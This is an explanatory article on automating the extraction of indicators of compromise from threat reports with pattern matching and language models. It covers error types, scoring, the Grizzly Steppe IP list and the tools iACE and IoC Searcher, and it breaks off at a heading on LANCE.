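# Extracting indicators of compromise with language models: what can be automated and what analysts must check

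## What indicators of compromise are and how extraction is scored

An indicator of compromise (IoC) is a technical trace that suggests malicious activity on a computer or network, such as the domain name that a piece of malware connects to or the fingerprint of a malicious file. Defenders collect indicators so that they can block them or search their own systems for them. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), published by the US standards agency NIST, gives a common definition of an indicator as an artefact or observable suggesting that an attack is imminent or under way, or that a compromise may already have happened. An indicator doesn't prove a compromise, because a laptop that has looked up a listed domain may carry the malware, or its owner may have clicked the link in the report that listed it.

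Many indicators reach defenders in threat reports, which security companies, researchers and government agencies publish after investigating attacks. The indicators are scattered through paragraphs, tables and appendices, and somebody has to extract them. In 2016, Johnson and colleagues described this extraction as largely manual, and manual processing as slow, tedious and error-prone. Security teams now also use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, for this job. A model that makes some errors is not necessarily worse than the person it replaces. Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues (2023) report from their own experience that people often mistype indicators during busy incidents, in the Internet Engineering Task Force's RFC 9424, *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence*.

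### The main types

All the examples below are invented, and the domains and addresses come from ranges that nobody can register for real use.

| Type | Invented example | What an attacker must do to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | `9f1c3a7be04d5526c8e17f90ab3d6e42` | Change a single bit of the file |
| IP address | `203.0.113.45` | Move to another server or proxy |
| Domain name | `updates.example.net` | Register and host another name |
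| URL | `https://updates.example.net/a/load.php` | Rename the page or move it |
| Email subject line | "Overdue invoice 4471" | Type another one |
| File path | `C:\Users\Public\svch0st.exe` | Change the malware's settings or code |
| Network artefact | A browser identification string with one space too many | Work out what gave the tool away, then fix it |
| Behaviour | Stealing stored login data from one machine and reusing it on others | Learn another way to work |

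A hash is a fixed-length string that a program computes from a file's entire content. The common MD5 method produces 32 characters, and SHA-256 produces 64. Even a tiny change to the file produces a very different string.

The domain name `updates.example.net` looks like any other, and only an account of how it was used makes it an indicator. Until someone has judged from that account that the domain is malicious, the string is a candidate indicator.

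### The pyramid of pain

In February 2013, the security company Mandiant published a report on the hacking group APT1, with seven appendices of technical detail. In *The Pyramid of Pain*, David Bianco (2013) complained that almost no one was using the report's indicators effectively. Defenders were discussing the long list of domain names, but hardly anyone discussed the appendix on how more than 40 of the group's tools behaved. To show why this was a mistake, Bianco arranged indicators in a pyramid, where a higher indicator causes the attacker more trouble when defenders can detect and block it.

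Hashes are at the bottom. Adding one empty byte to a file changes its hash, so Bianco thought that in many cases hashes might not be worth tracking. IP addresses come next, and an attacker who uses an anonymising service may change address without noticing. Domain names take a little more effort to change, since the attacker must register and host them, and a new one can take a day or two to become visible across the internet. The next level is the traces that tools leave on networks and machines. If defenders detect these, the attacker has to reconfigure or rebuild the tool. Tools themselves are the level above, and an attacker who loses one has to find or write another and learn to use it. Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), meaning the attacker's behaviour, are at the top. An attacker who can no longer use any familiar method has to start from scratch or give up.

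Paine and colleagues look at the same pyramid from the defender's side, where indicators that an attacker can easily change are a fragile defence. They add a second scale, "precision" (different from the precision score below), which runs the opposite way. A hash identifies one file and almost never raises a false alarm, whereas the identification string that a tool sends to web servers may be the same one that ordinary software sends. Indicators of the same type can also differ in quality. An IP address is a good indicator if the attacker owns the server, a weaker one if a cloud company keeps reassigning the address to new customers, and weaker still if the attacker has broken into a legitimate website that continues to serve its visitors.

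The pyramid implies that defenders should focus on its upper levels. CISA, the lead US government agency for cybersecurity, notes in its *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) that domains and IP addresses have a limited "shelf-life" because attackers change their infrastructure between campaigns and sometimes during them. It tells other agencies to detect behaviour when possible. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes a detection method based on the same idea.

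Paine and colleagues give three reasons why hashes and domains are still worth extracting. First, attackers who could change an indicator often don't, so defenders who fail to block a known one miss a chance to stop them. Second, lifespan varies within a type: the hash of a phishing document may go stale sooner than that of the remote-control program it installs. Third, some attackers are less able or less willing to change than others. Their example is APT33, a group that the security industry considers state-sponsored. The first set of indicators that British investigators and companies shared against it had 21 entries: 9 hashes and email subject lines, 5 IP addresses and 7 domains. Paine and colleagues also say that blocking the addresses and domains of servers running Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack tool, disrupts attackers if defenders refresh the list regularly. This is testimony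 from people who protect public bodies, not a measured effect, but it is hard to dismiss. With a list as short as the one for APT33, an extractor that misses a single entry loses about 5% of the indicators.

Sometimes there is no list of domain names to extract, because the malware computes them as it runs, using a domain generation algorithm. Flubot, which infected Android phones, produced 25,000 candidate names a month. To get such indicators, a defender has to rebuild the algorithm and run it, and may settle for reasonable coverage instead of a complete list.

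### One indicator in use

Suppose a report says that a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker hidden access to a machine, connects to `updates.example.net`. An analyst extracts the domain, often converting it into STIX, a standard machine-readable format, and then has to decide how far to trust it. To do so, the analyst needs to know who published it, when they last saw it in use, and what it was used for. Paine and colleagues consider an indicator without such context of little use, because defenders need it to decide whether to log, monitor or block the traffic. Johnson and colleagues observe that some organisations accept occasionally blocking harmless traffic, while others need their services so badly that they only monitor a possible threat.

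Our analyst chooses to block the domain and adds it to the blocklist of the company's DNS resolver, the server that translates names into IP addresses. This one entry stops every machine that relies on the resolver from looking up the domain, including phones and old equipment on which nobody can install security software. The British government runs a filter of this kind for more than 925 public bodies. In 2021, the filter blocked over 160 million of 602 billion queries.

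A blocklist cannot reveal earlier contact with the domain, so the analyst also searches the stored DNS logs for it. This is a form of threat hunting, which means looking for intruders without waiting for an alarm. The search finds that a laptop in the accounts department looked up the domain eleven times, starting three weeks before the report came out. Such a search works only if the company has kept its logs long enough and the attacker has not tampered with them. The domain must also have been extracted correctly, since a search for a misspelt one returns no matches.

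The match starts an incident response, and the responders first work out which machines, accounts and data are affected. CISA recommends following the trail of network data and checking machine, firewall and proxy logs for related traces. The responders find the backdoor on the laptop, compute its hash and search for that hash on other machines. They find two more infected machines, one of which has been connecting to a second domain that the published report didn't list. They add that domain to the blocklist too and search the logs again. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), NIST advises teams to keep the related indicators in each incident's record and to revise their estimate of the scope as they go. Months later, the attacker has abandoned `updates.example.net`, and the defenders should remove it from the blocklist before it causes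 false alarms.

### Defanging and other obstacles in the text

Threat reports are full of addresses that nobody should visit. Many programs turn anything that looks like a web address into a clickable link, and some mail systems fetch links in advance to scan them. A stray click can reveal the analyst's IP address and employer, deliver the malware, or alert the attacker to the investigation, according to *Safe and Reversible Sharing of Malicious URLs and Indicators* (Grimminck, 2026). Report writers therefore "defang" indicators by writing `example[.]com` for `example.com` and `hxxp` for `http`, so that people can still read the address but software does not treat it as live.

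An extractor has to undo this, but authors use different spellings. Grimminck cites `h**p`, `hXXp` and a dot in round brackets as variants that can break tools expecting another form, and proposes a single form, `[https]://updates[.]example[.]net`, with exact rules for reversing it. The proposal was a draft in April 2026 and is not an internet standard. Even if it were adopted, existing reports would keep their old spellings.

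A report's format can also cause extraction errors. Many reports are PDF files, and a program that extracts their text may read a table in the wrong order and put a hash beside the wrong file name. A screenshot of the attacker's code contains no text to extract unless another program recognises the characters. If a line break splits a 64-character SHA-256 hash exactly in the middle, it leaves two 32-character strings, each of which has the form of a valid MD5 hash.

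Reports also contain harmless strings that look like indicators. An invented example is "The backdoor first contacts example.com to test the connection, then reports to updates.example[.]net; our earlier analysis is at example.org." Only updates.example[.]net is an indicator, but pattern matching, which uses fixed rules called regular expressions to find strings by their form, returns all three domains. It may also return `install.sh`, a file name that has the form of a domain, or a four-part version number that looks like an IP address. One URL can also contain another, as when a legitimate site's redirect link includes the malicious address in its second half.

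### What a language model does when it extracts

A language model works in tokens, pieces of text that are often just a few characters long. Given the report and an instruction to list its indicators, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the answer and repeats the step until the answer ends. It therefore generates each indicator instead of copying it. A trained model usually reproduces the source correctly because the right next token gets nearly all of the probability, but it can make mistakes. Hashes are a hard case because their characters follow no pattern and a hash with one wrong digit still looks valid. The model may also replace an unusual spelling with a familiar one, writing `login.example.net` where the source has `l0gin.example.net`, with a zero. It may add a plausible sixth domain to a list of five real ones. Unlike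 a regular expression, though, the model can use context. The words "to test the connection" affect the probabilities, so the model can leave out `example.com`.

### Four kinds of error

A hallucinated indicator is one that neither appears in the source nor can be derived from it. The second condition is needed because of defanging. If a report prints `updates.example.net` with brackets, the version without brackets is still correct. An altered indicator is a real one with an error in it, such as a changed character or a truncated path. It can be hard to distinguish from a hallucinated one, since a badly garbled domain resembles an invented one. A misjudged indicator is extracted correctly but wrongly labeled as malicious or benign. A missed indicator is in the source but not in the answer.

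A program can restore defanged indicators and then search the source for every string in the output, which exposes hallucinated indicators and most altered ones. This search cannot catch a benign domain that the model labeled malicious, because the domain does appear in the report. It also cannot find missed indicators, because they are not in the output.

### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers score an extractor by comparing its output with a ground truth, a set of correct answers that experts have usually labelled by hand. Precision is the share of extracted indicators that are correct. Recall is the share of the true indicators in the source that the extractor found.

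Take an invented report with 20 true indicators. A model returns 18 strings as malicious, and 15 of them are correct. Its errors are these:

| Error | Number | Wrong strings in the output | True indicators lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated domain | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Altered hash | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Benign domain called malicious | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Malicious IP address called benign | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Missed file paths | 3 | 0 | 3 |
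| Total | 7 | 3 | 5 |

Precision is 15 ÷ 18, or 83%. Recall is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. The F1 score combines them as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.833 × 0.75 ÷ 1.583 = 0.79

The altered hash counts as two errors, a wrong string in the output and a true indicator missing from it. Correcting its one wrong digit would raise precision to 89%, recall to 80% and F1 to 84%.

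The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an extractor can't score well by returning everything. Suppose the same report also contains 60 harmless strings that look like indicators, and a pattern matcher returns all 80. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 25%. The ordinary average would be 62.5%, but the F1 is 40%.

Two published F1 scores may still not be comparable, because researchers can settle details that the formula leaves open in different ways. They must decide whether `203.0.113.45:8080` matches `203.0.113.45`, and whether a model that returns only the domain of a URL in the ground truth gets full, partial or no credit. How they average the results can matter more than either decision. Suppose one report has 200 hashes and the extractor finds them all, while a second has 5 domains and it finds 1. Pooling the indicators gives a recall of 201 out of 205,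 or 98%, while averaging the recall of the two reports gives 60%.

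## The Grizzly Steppe list of 2016 and how reliable an indicator must be

An extractor with an F1 score of 100% has reproduced everything the experts found in the source, but the source itself may be wrong or misleading. A well-known example is a list of 876 IP addresses that the US government published on 29 December 2016, the day it announced sanctions against Russia for interfering in the presidential election. The list accompanied a Joint Analysis Report by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the FBI on Russian intelligence services' hacking, which they called Grizzly Steppe. The agencies wanted companies to search their own systems for the same attackers.

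### A laptop in Vermont

Burlington Electric Department, the city-owned utility of Burlington, Vermont, received the indicators that Thursday. Its general manager, Neale Lunderville, described the next two days to Hackett (2017) in *Hear the ‘Hacked’ Vermont Utility Manager In His Own Words*. Staff loaded the indicators into the utility's scanning system. On Friday morning an employee went to check email at Yahoo.com, and the system matched the connection to a listed IP address. The utility took the laptop off the network and told the federal authorities. The laptop had been on the business network, which is separate from the systems that control the grid.

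On the same day, the Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US electric grid through a utility in Vermont. The utility, Burlington Electric Department (2016), first announced on Friday that it had "detected the malware" in a single laptop, and later changed this to "suspicious Internet traffic". After the utility explained that the laptop was not connected to the grid, the Post corrected its story. It later added an editor's note withdrawing the claim about the grid; the note appears in The Hill's *Washington Post corrects story on Vermont utility breach*.

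*Vermont utility apparently not a target of Russian hacking*, the Post's follow-up as published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that investigators had found Neutrino on the laptop. Neutrino is a package of tools that criminals commonly use to deliver malware, and it did not appear to be connected with Grizzly Steppe. The match was a false alarm about Russian spies, but it happened to lead investigators to Neutrino.

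### What was on the list

Many of the addresses belonged to Tor, a network of volunteer-run servers that hides its users' IP addresses. Traffic leaves the network through an exit node, so the website a user visits receives only that node's address. Russian hackers may well have used the listed nodes, but thousands of other people did too.

Estimates of the share of listed addresses that belonged to Tor range from 15% to 49%, depending on the method. Two analyses by security companies, Wordfence's *US Govt Data Shows Russia Used Outdated Ukrainian PHP Malware* (2016) and Dark Cubed's *Russian Hackers, Elections, and Data Driven Analytics*, counted addresses that Tor was using at the time. The Intercept's *The U.S. Government Thinks Thousands of Russian Hackers Are Reading My Blog* (2017) also counted former nodes.

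| Count by | Method | Tor addresses out of 876 |
|---|---|---|
| Wordfence | Look up the name registered for each address | 134 (15%) |
| Dark Cubed | Compare with a list of all current Tor nodes | 211 (24%) |
| The Intercept, first version | Compare with archived lists of exit nodes since September 2014 | 367 (42%) |
| The Intercept, updated | Compare with the Tor Project's fuller historical data | 426 (49%) |

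The 15% is probably too low, since a node's registered name may not show that it belongs to Tor. About a quarter is a better estimate for the time of publication, and AP's *Cyber experts report 'chasing ghosts' after US warning* gives nearly the same share.

Other addresses belonged to some of the busiest services on the internet. The security company RSA, which distributed the list to customers through its NetWitness platform, picked out eleven addresses belonging to Yahoo (four of them), Twitter, Akamai, Google, Microsoft and a university. Robert M. Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, estimated that at least 30% of the addresses on the list were Tor nodes, proxies, rented servers and the like, and mostly useless as published.

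Companies that searched their logs for the indicators therefore found many matches. Lee told AP that every Dragos customer that tried the indicators got alerts, and that all of them were bad. A journalist at The Intercept found more than 80,000 requests from listed addresses in the logs of a personal blog. One was the journalist's own request, made through Tor while testing some software.

Some addresses on the list were still sources of malicious traffic. Wordfence, which protects WordPress websites, had seen 385 of them attack its customers' sites in the previous 60 days. But it saw nothing that tied these addresses to Russia, and thought that many different attackers were probably using them. An address can therefore be a correct indicator of malicious activity even if it is attributed to the wrong attacker.

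DHS and the FBI had cautioned in the report that some of the traffic might be legitimate. In February 2017, DHS's *Enhanced Analysis of GRIZZLY STEPPE Activity* (2017) stated more plainly that most Tor traffic has nothing to do with Grizzly Steppe, and that a Tor address in a log is only a reason to review the traffic. DHS also published rules for detecting the code and network traffic of the group's tools, which are higher on Bianco's pyramid than IP addresses.

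### Correct copying and correct intelligence

A perfect extractor would have returned all 876 addresses, including Yahoo's. RSA likewise left all the doubtful addresses in the NetWitness feed because it did not want to alter another organisation's information, but it warned customers about them.

A language model's ability to use context would have helped little here. The file gave a country for some addresses and included a request to look for others, but, as Lee complained, it didn't show which campaign they belonged to or when the attackers had used them. The model could have repeated the general caution, but somebody had to compare the addresses with outside data, such as the public lists of Tor nodes, to find out which ones it applied to. That comparison is separate from extraction, and a score against the text of the report doesn't measure it.

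A published list can also contain copying errors. CISA's *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025) advised organisations to consider alerting on or blocking a list of hosting and similar services, with exceptions for legitimate use. Hjelmvik (2026), in *CISA mixup of IOC domains*, suspects that two of the entries, `accesscan[.]org` and `glize[.]com`, are typing errors. A later Google report on a Chinese espionage group lists `accesscam[.]org`, `giize[.]com` and `gleeze[.]com`, which all belong to a provider whose services attackers often abuse. `accesscan[.]org` seems never to have existed, and `glize[.]com` was the website of a marketing company in Malta. If Hjelmvik is right, defenders who followed the advice blocked a harmless company's website and left the abused domains open.

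A program that checks every extracted string against the source would approve both domains, because CISA printed them. A language model that had seen the other spelling might silently write `accesscam[.]org`. By the definitions used so far, this would be an altered indicator, even if it were the right domain. It would be safer to copy the entry as printed and attach a note about the suspected error, so an analyst can decide.

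### Blocking

Ordinary precision gives every wrong entry the same weight, but a wrong entry does harm only when somebody tries to reach the harmless site it blocks. A company might have to choose between two blocklists of 1,000 domains each. The correct entries on either list would stop the same 20 malicious requests a day. The first list has 50 wrong entries, all for domains that nobody at the company visits. The second has one wrong entry, but it is the company's webmail service, which staff contact 40,000 times a day.

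| | 50 wrong entries, unused | 1 wrong entry, webmail |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary precision | 950 ÷ 1,000 = 95% | 999 ÷ 1,000 = 99.9% |
| Harmless requests blocked per day | 0 | 40,000 |
| Precision weighted by traffic | 20 ÷ 20 = 100% | 20 ÷ 40,020 = 0.05% |

The weighted figure is the share of blocked requests that were malicious. The list with fifty errors is far better by this measure, although its ordinary precision is lower.

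Dark Cubed ranked the Grizzly Steppe addresses by how many of its customers had seen each one in their network traffic. DHS had labelled some of the addresses as command-and-control servers, which attackers use to direct their malware. Four of the most widely seen addresses with that label were Yahoo servers.

A company can run the same test before it blocks anything by counting how many of its machines contacted each new entry in the past month. If half the staff use a domain every day, a person should check the entry first. A low count doesn't always mean an entry is safe to block, since a company may contact its payroll provider only once a month and still badly need to reach it. Such services belong on a list of exceptions.

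### Hunting and scoping

In a hunt, an analyst spends time examining and dismissing the matches for a wrong entry, but the entry doesn't interrupt anyone's work. The analyst can often dismiss all the matches for one Yahoo address together. But if the extractor misses an indicator, an intrusion may stay hidden. Hunters can therefore accept lower precision for higher recall.

emptywheel's *On the Joint Analysis Review, aka the False Tor Node Positives Report* (2017) includes an explanation of the Grizzly Steppe list by Jonathan Zdziarski, a security researcher. He said, roughly, that the government did not know how many systems Russia had penetrated, so it published loose indicators to get administrators to look, expecting a few real finds among many false ones. emptywheel, a political blog, objected that false positives waste other people's limited resources, not the intelligence agencies'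 own. The objection seems fair. According to AP, one business spent an hour on the phone with its security adviser after matching a listed address that turned out to be Microsoft's server for crash reports.

How much recall a hunt needs depends on how many traces the attacker leaves. Suppose that an extractor has a recall of 0.8, so it misses each indicator with probability 0.2, and that the misses are independent. A search with the extracted list overlooks an infected machine only if the extractor missed every indicator that the machine shows. For a machine with *n* indicators, the probability is 0.2 to the power *n*:

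| Indicators on the machine | Probability of overlooking it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% |

Scoping an incident takes higher recall than discovering it, because the responders need to find every affected machine. Suppose an attacker has infected five machines, and each shows a single, different indicator. At 80% recall, a search has a 99.97% chance (1 − 0.2⁵) of finding at least one machine, which is enough to discover the incident, but only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of finding all five. The responders can improve on this by searching again with new indicators from the machines they have found.

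In practice, misses are often not independent, which makes these figures too optimistic. An extractor may lose a whole table because it was a screenshot, every file path because it handles paths badly, or the last page of a long appendix. Reports also tend to list the traces of one malicious program together, and a machine infected with that program shows just those traces. If the extractor loses the table that lists them, it misses all five indicators at once. In the extreme case, where the five are always found or missed together, the probability of overlooking the machine is 20%, the same as with a single indicator. A team that knows only the average recall can't tell whether its risk is nearer to 0.03% or 20%. It would also have to check which indicators the extractor missed and where they appeared in the report.

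### False alarms and the people who check them

Matches from a new list reach analysts who already have too many alarms. Yang and colleagues collected 115 million network alerts over four years, or nearly 80,000 a day, from one security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. The researchers know of 11 successful attacks in that period, about one for every ten million alerts. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) still describes the number of false alarms as overwhelming.

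Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measured rate. Another practitioner found a real threat in 1 of every 100 alerts investigated, while a third considered 50 of every 200 legitimate. The sample was small and not random, so the study is better evidence of what the false alarms are than of how many there are.

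Judging by the interviews, most false alarms are "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detects what it was told to look for but the activity is legitimate. One SOC had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale raised an alarm. The alert at Burlington Electric was also a benign trigger. The laptop really had contacted a listed address, so a better scanner would have raised the same alarm, and only a better list could have prevented it.

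Too many false alarms also make people distrust the true ones. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the retailer Target. A new detection tool found the malware, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, this is common because SOCs that see many false positives don't want automated decisions to disrupt the business. If an extractor fills a blocklist with doubtful entries, a team may likewise turn off automatic blocking and lose the protection of the correct entries too.

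### Expiry

One of the lead analysts interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues found many network alarms unreliable because IP addresses and domains go out of date. Two of the Tor counts give a rough idea of the turnover. Of the 876 Grizzly Steppe addresses, 426 had been Tor nodes at some point, but only 211 were on the list of current nodes that Dark Cubed used. About half of the 426 had apparently left the network, though the comparison is inexact because the data came from different sources.

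Lee therefore wants every IP address to come with the dates when the attackers were using it. Suppose attackers used an address from March to May 2016. By December it may belong to a bakery, and blocking it then would stop only legitimate traffic. The address is still useful for searching old logs. A connection in April 2016 deserves an investigation, while one in December probably doesn't, so limiting the search to March through May raises fewer false alarms and still finds the real contacts.

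An extractor should therefore return each indicator with its dates of use whenever the report gives them. The publication date is a poor substitute because the attackers may have stopped using the indicator months earlier. If the report gives no dates, the field should stay empty so that an analyst can see they are missing.

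## Pattern matching and a sharing platform on threat reports

The Grizzly Steppe addresses came in a file that a scanner could load directly. In most threat reports, a program first has to find the indicators in the prose, usually by pattern matching. Pattern matching is fast, costs little to run, and produces the same output every time, so a language model is worth using only if it does some part of the job better.

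### How a pattern finds an indicator

A program tries a regular expression at every position in a document. A simple one for IP addresses is:

`\d{1,3}\.\d{1,3}\.\d{1,3}\.\d{1,3}`

Here `\d` stands for any digit, `{1,3}` means one to three of them, and `\.` is a dot. In the invented sentence "Version 4.8.3.12 of the backdoor connects to 203.0.113.45.", the program scans from left to right and first returns the version number, `4.8.3.12`, because it consists of four numbers separated by dots. It then returns `203.0.113.45`.

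This pattern also accepts `999.10.20.30`, although no number in an IP address can be higher than 255. *Acing the IOC Game* (Liao, Yuan and colleagues, 2016) gives a stricter pattern that allows only 0 to 255, but a match can begin partway through a number. Given `999.10.20.30`, a program using this pattern skips the first 9 and returns `99.10.20.30`, so even a pattern matcher can produce an altered indicator.

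Hashes are easier to find. The pattern `\b[a-fA-F\d]{64}\b` finds SHA-256 hashes by matching exactly 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, with a word boundary (`\b`) at both ends. Changing 64 to 32 finds MD5 hashes, and changing it to 40 finds hashes made with SHA-1, another common method.

A pattern for domains might be `([a-z0-9-]+\.)+[a-z]{2,}`, meaning one or more groups of letters, digits and hyphens, each followed by a dot, and then at least two letters. It also matches two words with no space after the full stop between them. Many tools therefore compare the ending with the official list of top-level domains, which has more than 1,500 entries. This check rejects `server.The` but accepts file names such as `install.sh` and `update.zip`, because `.sh` is the country ending of Saint Helena and `.zip` is also on the list.

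Most tools find defanged indicators with a pattern that allows brackets around each dot, then restore the normal spelling. Others restore the whole text first, which risks changing passages that contain no indicator.

No refinement of this kind can separate a malicious domain from a cited one. Suppose one report links to a GitHub page as further reading, and another names the same page as the place where the attackers stored their malware. The page is an indicator of compromise only in the second report. A rule that looks only at the string gives the same result for both, so it must misclassify one of them.

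### iACE and the grammar of a sentence

Liao and colleagues tried to solve this years before today's language models, with a system called iACE. They had noticed that security blogs describe indicators in predictable ways. For example, in "The Trojan downloads a file ok.zip from the server", the file name is the object of "downloads". In a sentence about Microsoft releasing a patch called `MSMSv25-Patch1.zip`, the file name has the same form but relates differently to the words around it.

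iACE first discards articles that are unlikely to contain indicators, such as product news. In the rest, it looks for sentences with both a candidate indicator and one of 5,283 context terms, such as "download", "attachment" or "registry". A parser then works out the grammar of the sentence, and iACE keeps the shortest path of grammatical relations between the candidate and the context term. It also keeps any "not" attached to the path, so that it can reject a file that the malware "does not modify".

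The next step is to compare this path with paths from sentences that people have already labelled. iACE pairs every word on one path with every word on the other. It links two pairs if the same grammatical relation, in the same direction, connects the words on both paths. With these links in a matrix *A*, the similarity of the two paths is the sum of all the entries of

I + λA + λ²A² + … = (I − λA)⁻¹

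where *I* is the identity matrix, and each power of *A* counts the routes of that length that the two paths share. The factor λ, which is 0.9 for simple paths, makes longer routes count for less. Take two paths of three words, each with two different relations. If both relations agree, the paths have 9 pairs of words, 2 shared single steps and 1 shared double step, so the similarity is 9 + 2 × 0.9 + 0.81 = 11.61. If only the first relation agrees, it is 9 + 0.9 = 9.9. A classifier uses the similarities to 1,500 sentences with real indicators and 3,000 with lookalikes to decide whether the candidate is an indicator.

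Liao and colleagues ran iACE on 71,000 articles from 45 blogs, and it returned about 900,000 items. They checked the results from 820 articles by hand and found a precision of 95% and a recall of 90%. On another sample of 500 articles, they compared iACE with the extractor in AlienVault's Open Threat Exchange, a platform where security teams share indicators. iACE had a precision of 98% and a recall of 93%, against 72% and 56% for AlienVault. Part of the gap in recall may be because AlienVault recognised 8 categories of indicator, while iACE found 427. One of AlienVault's typical errors was to treat an article's reference links as malicious URLs.

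These high scores depend on tidy professional prose. The parser became less accurate as sentences got longer, and a missing space after a full stop could join two sentences and cause parsing errors. Liao and colleagues doubted that the method would work as well on forums. The method also classifies a candidate mostly from the sentence it appears in. If a report names a domain in one paragraph and explains in the next that it belongs to a victim, that can't be determined from the grammar of the first sentence.

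### GoodFATR and IoC Searcher

Later tools often didn't analyze grammar. *The Rise of GoodFATR* (Caballero, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) describes a platform that collects threat reports from blogs, social media and archives. Its extractor, IoC Searcher, finds 41 types of indicator with regular expressions, then runs a separate check on each match that can do calculations a regular expression can't. For example, a Bitcoin address contains a checksum, a few characters computed from the others, so the check can reject a string that has the right form but the wrong checksum.

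Caballero and colleagues compared IoC Searcher with seven other free tools on 4,420 reports. Labelling so many by hand would have taken too long, so they used a majority vote of the tools' results. A string counted as correct if most of the tools that support its indicator type found it, and as an error if most did not. By this measure IoC Searcher had a precision of 95%, a recall of 97% and an F1 of 96%, the best of the eight. It processed the whole set in about 47 minutes, or less than a second per report. But a badly written pattern can get stuck trying combinations, and two of the other tools needed hours for certain documents.

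A majority vote among tools can be wrong. IoC Searcher got an F1 of only 3% for Bitcoin addresses because two other tools had mistaken thousands of hashes for addresses and formed the majority. When Caballero and colleagues checked the matches, IoC Searcher was right every time.

The tools agreed almost perfectly on hashes, with one exception. They agreed much less on URLs, where F1 ranged from 52% to 87%, and on file paths, where it ranged from 37% to 69%. A path can contain spaces, so it is hard to write a pattern that detects where the path ends. Some of the indicators described earlier, like the email subject line "Overdue invoice 4471", have no fixed form, so no general pattern will find them.

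The vote also measures only whether a string is a domain or a hash, not whether it is malicious. GoodFATR therefore uses a filter to remove private IP addresses, domains from which it has collected reports, strings that keep recurring in one publisher's reports or in nearly all reports, and the web's 100,000 most popular domains. Over 15 months, the platform extracted 978,151 indicators, and the filter removed 37% of them.

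To test the filter, an analyst read the context of 106 randomly chosen indicators and judged 29 malicious and 77 benign. Two of the other tools also have filters, which use fixed lists of harmless sites.

| Filter | Benign strings it let through, of 77 | Malicious strings it removed, of 29 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cacador | 69 | 0 | 30% |
| IOC Parser | 66 | 0 | 31% |
| IoC Searcher | 6 | 0 | 83% |

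IoC Searcher's filter is clearly the best of the three, but 29 malicious indicators are too few to show that it is safe. A filter that wrongly removes 10% of malicious indicators would remove none from a sample of 29 about one time in twenty. The rule about popular domains is particularly worrying because it would remove the GitHub page where the attackers stored their malware.

### Surplus strings and missing ones

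Without any filter, IoC Searcher's precision on the same sample would have been 29 ÷ 106, or 27%. Caballero and colleagues drew the sample from all their sources, including tweets, which often link to other pages. Over the 15 months, the filter removed 63% of the strings from Twitter but only 8% of those from APTnotes, an archive of reports on advanced hacking groups. A defender who extracts only from full reports will therefore probably see fewer harmless strings.

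Extra strings are easier to correct than missing ones. An analyst can review the 106 strings and delete the 77 harmless ones. AlienVault's platform missed 44% of the indicators in the comparison with iACE, and the analyst would have to reread the articles to find them.

Analysts could not reliably scope an incident with that many indicators missing. In the earlier example, an attacker has infected five machines, each showing a single, different indicator. If misses are independent, a search with iACE's list has a 70% chance of finding all five machines (0.93⁵), compared with 6% for AlienVault's list (0.56⁵).

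### How the errors arise

Many false positives are real addresses of harmless sites. A report may link to earlier research, name a legitimate service that the attackers abused, or mention a victim's website. It may also include the reporting company's own addresses, such as its blog or a contact email. GoodFATR tries to filter out these company addresses by removing the domains it has collected reports from, but this works only if the tool has a record of where a report came from, which it lacks for a PDF that a colleague sends by email.

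Most of the strings that the eight tools returned as IPv6 addresses, the newer and longer kind of IP address, were also false positives. They were serial numbers and fingerprints of digital certificates.

Placeholders are names that stand for something else. For example, a report might say that the malware sends stolen data to `attacker-site.com/upload`, where `attacker-site.com` stands for whichever server the attacker is using. The string has the form of a URL, and a list of popular or trusted sites won't filter it out. A system that looks for suspicious words nearby may be even more likely to treat it as an indicator, because the sentence describes malicious behaviour.

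Line breaks damage URLs as well as hashes. Caballero and colleagues note that programs which extract text from PDF files often split long URLs in footnotes. The pattern then finds nothing or returns only the first half of the URL, which counts as both a miss and a false positive. Joining every pair of lines doesn't solve this, because it would also merge separate entries in a list.

Liao and colleagues used a character-recognition program to read text in screenshots. At first, it was only about 70% accurate on images from the blogs. After they resized the images and added technical words such as "MD5" to the program's vocabulary, accuracy rose above 95% on a sample of 100 images. A pattern can still miss an indicator if the program misreads one character.

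Domains and ordinary IP addresses made up 99% of the strings that GoodFATR's filter removed. This is partly because its rules target them, but it is also to be expected, since report authors often cite websites and have little reason to print the hash of a harmless file. A team could accept most hashes from a pattern matcher with light checking and spend its time on the domains and URLs.

A language model can add little by finding more strings when indicators have a fixed form and appear in readable text. IoC Searcher's recall was already 97%, although this was measured against a vote among such tools, which can't count strings that they all missed. A model has more room to improve on deciding which of the strings found by patterns are indicators. It would have to beat GoodFATR's filter, which reached a precision of 83% without reading any of the context. By reading the context, a model could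 keep the GitHub page when the attackers stored malware there and drop it when the report only cites it. *Uncovering Reliable Indicators* (Froudakis, Avgetidis and colleagues, 2025) combines LANCE, a classifier based on a language model, with analysts who check its labels.

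## LANCE: a model labels what patterns find and analysts check it

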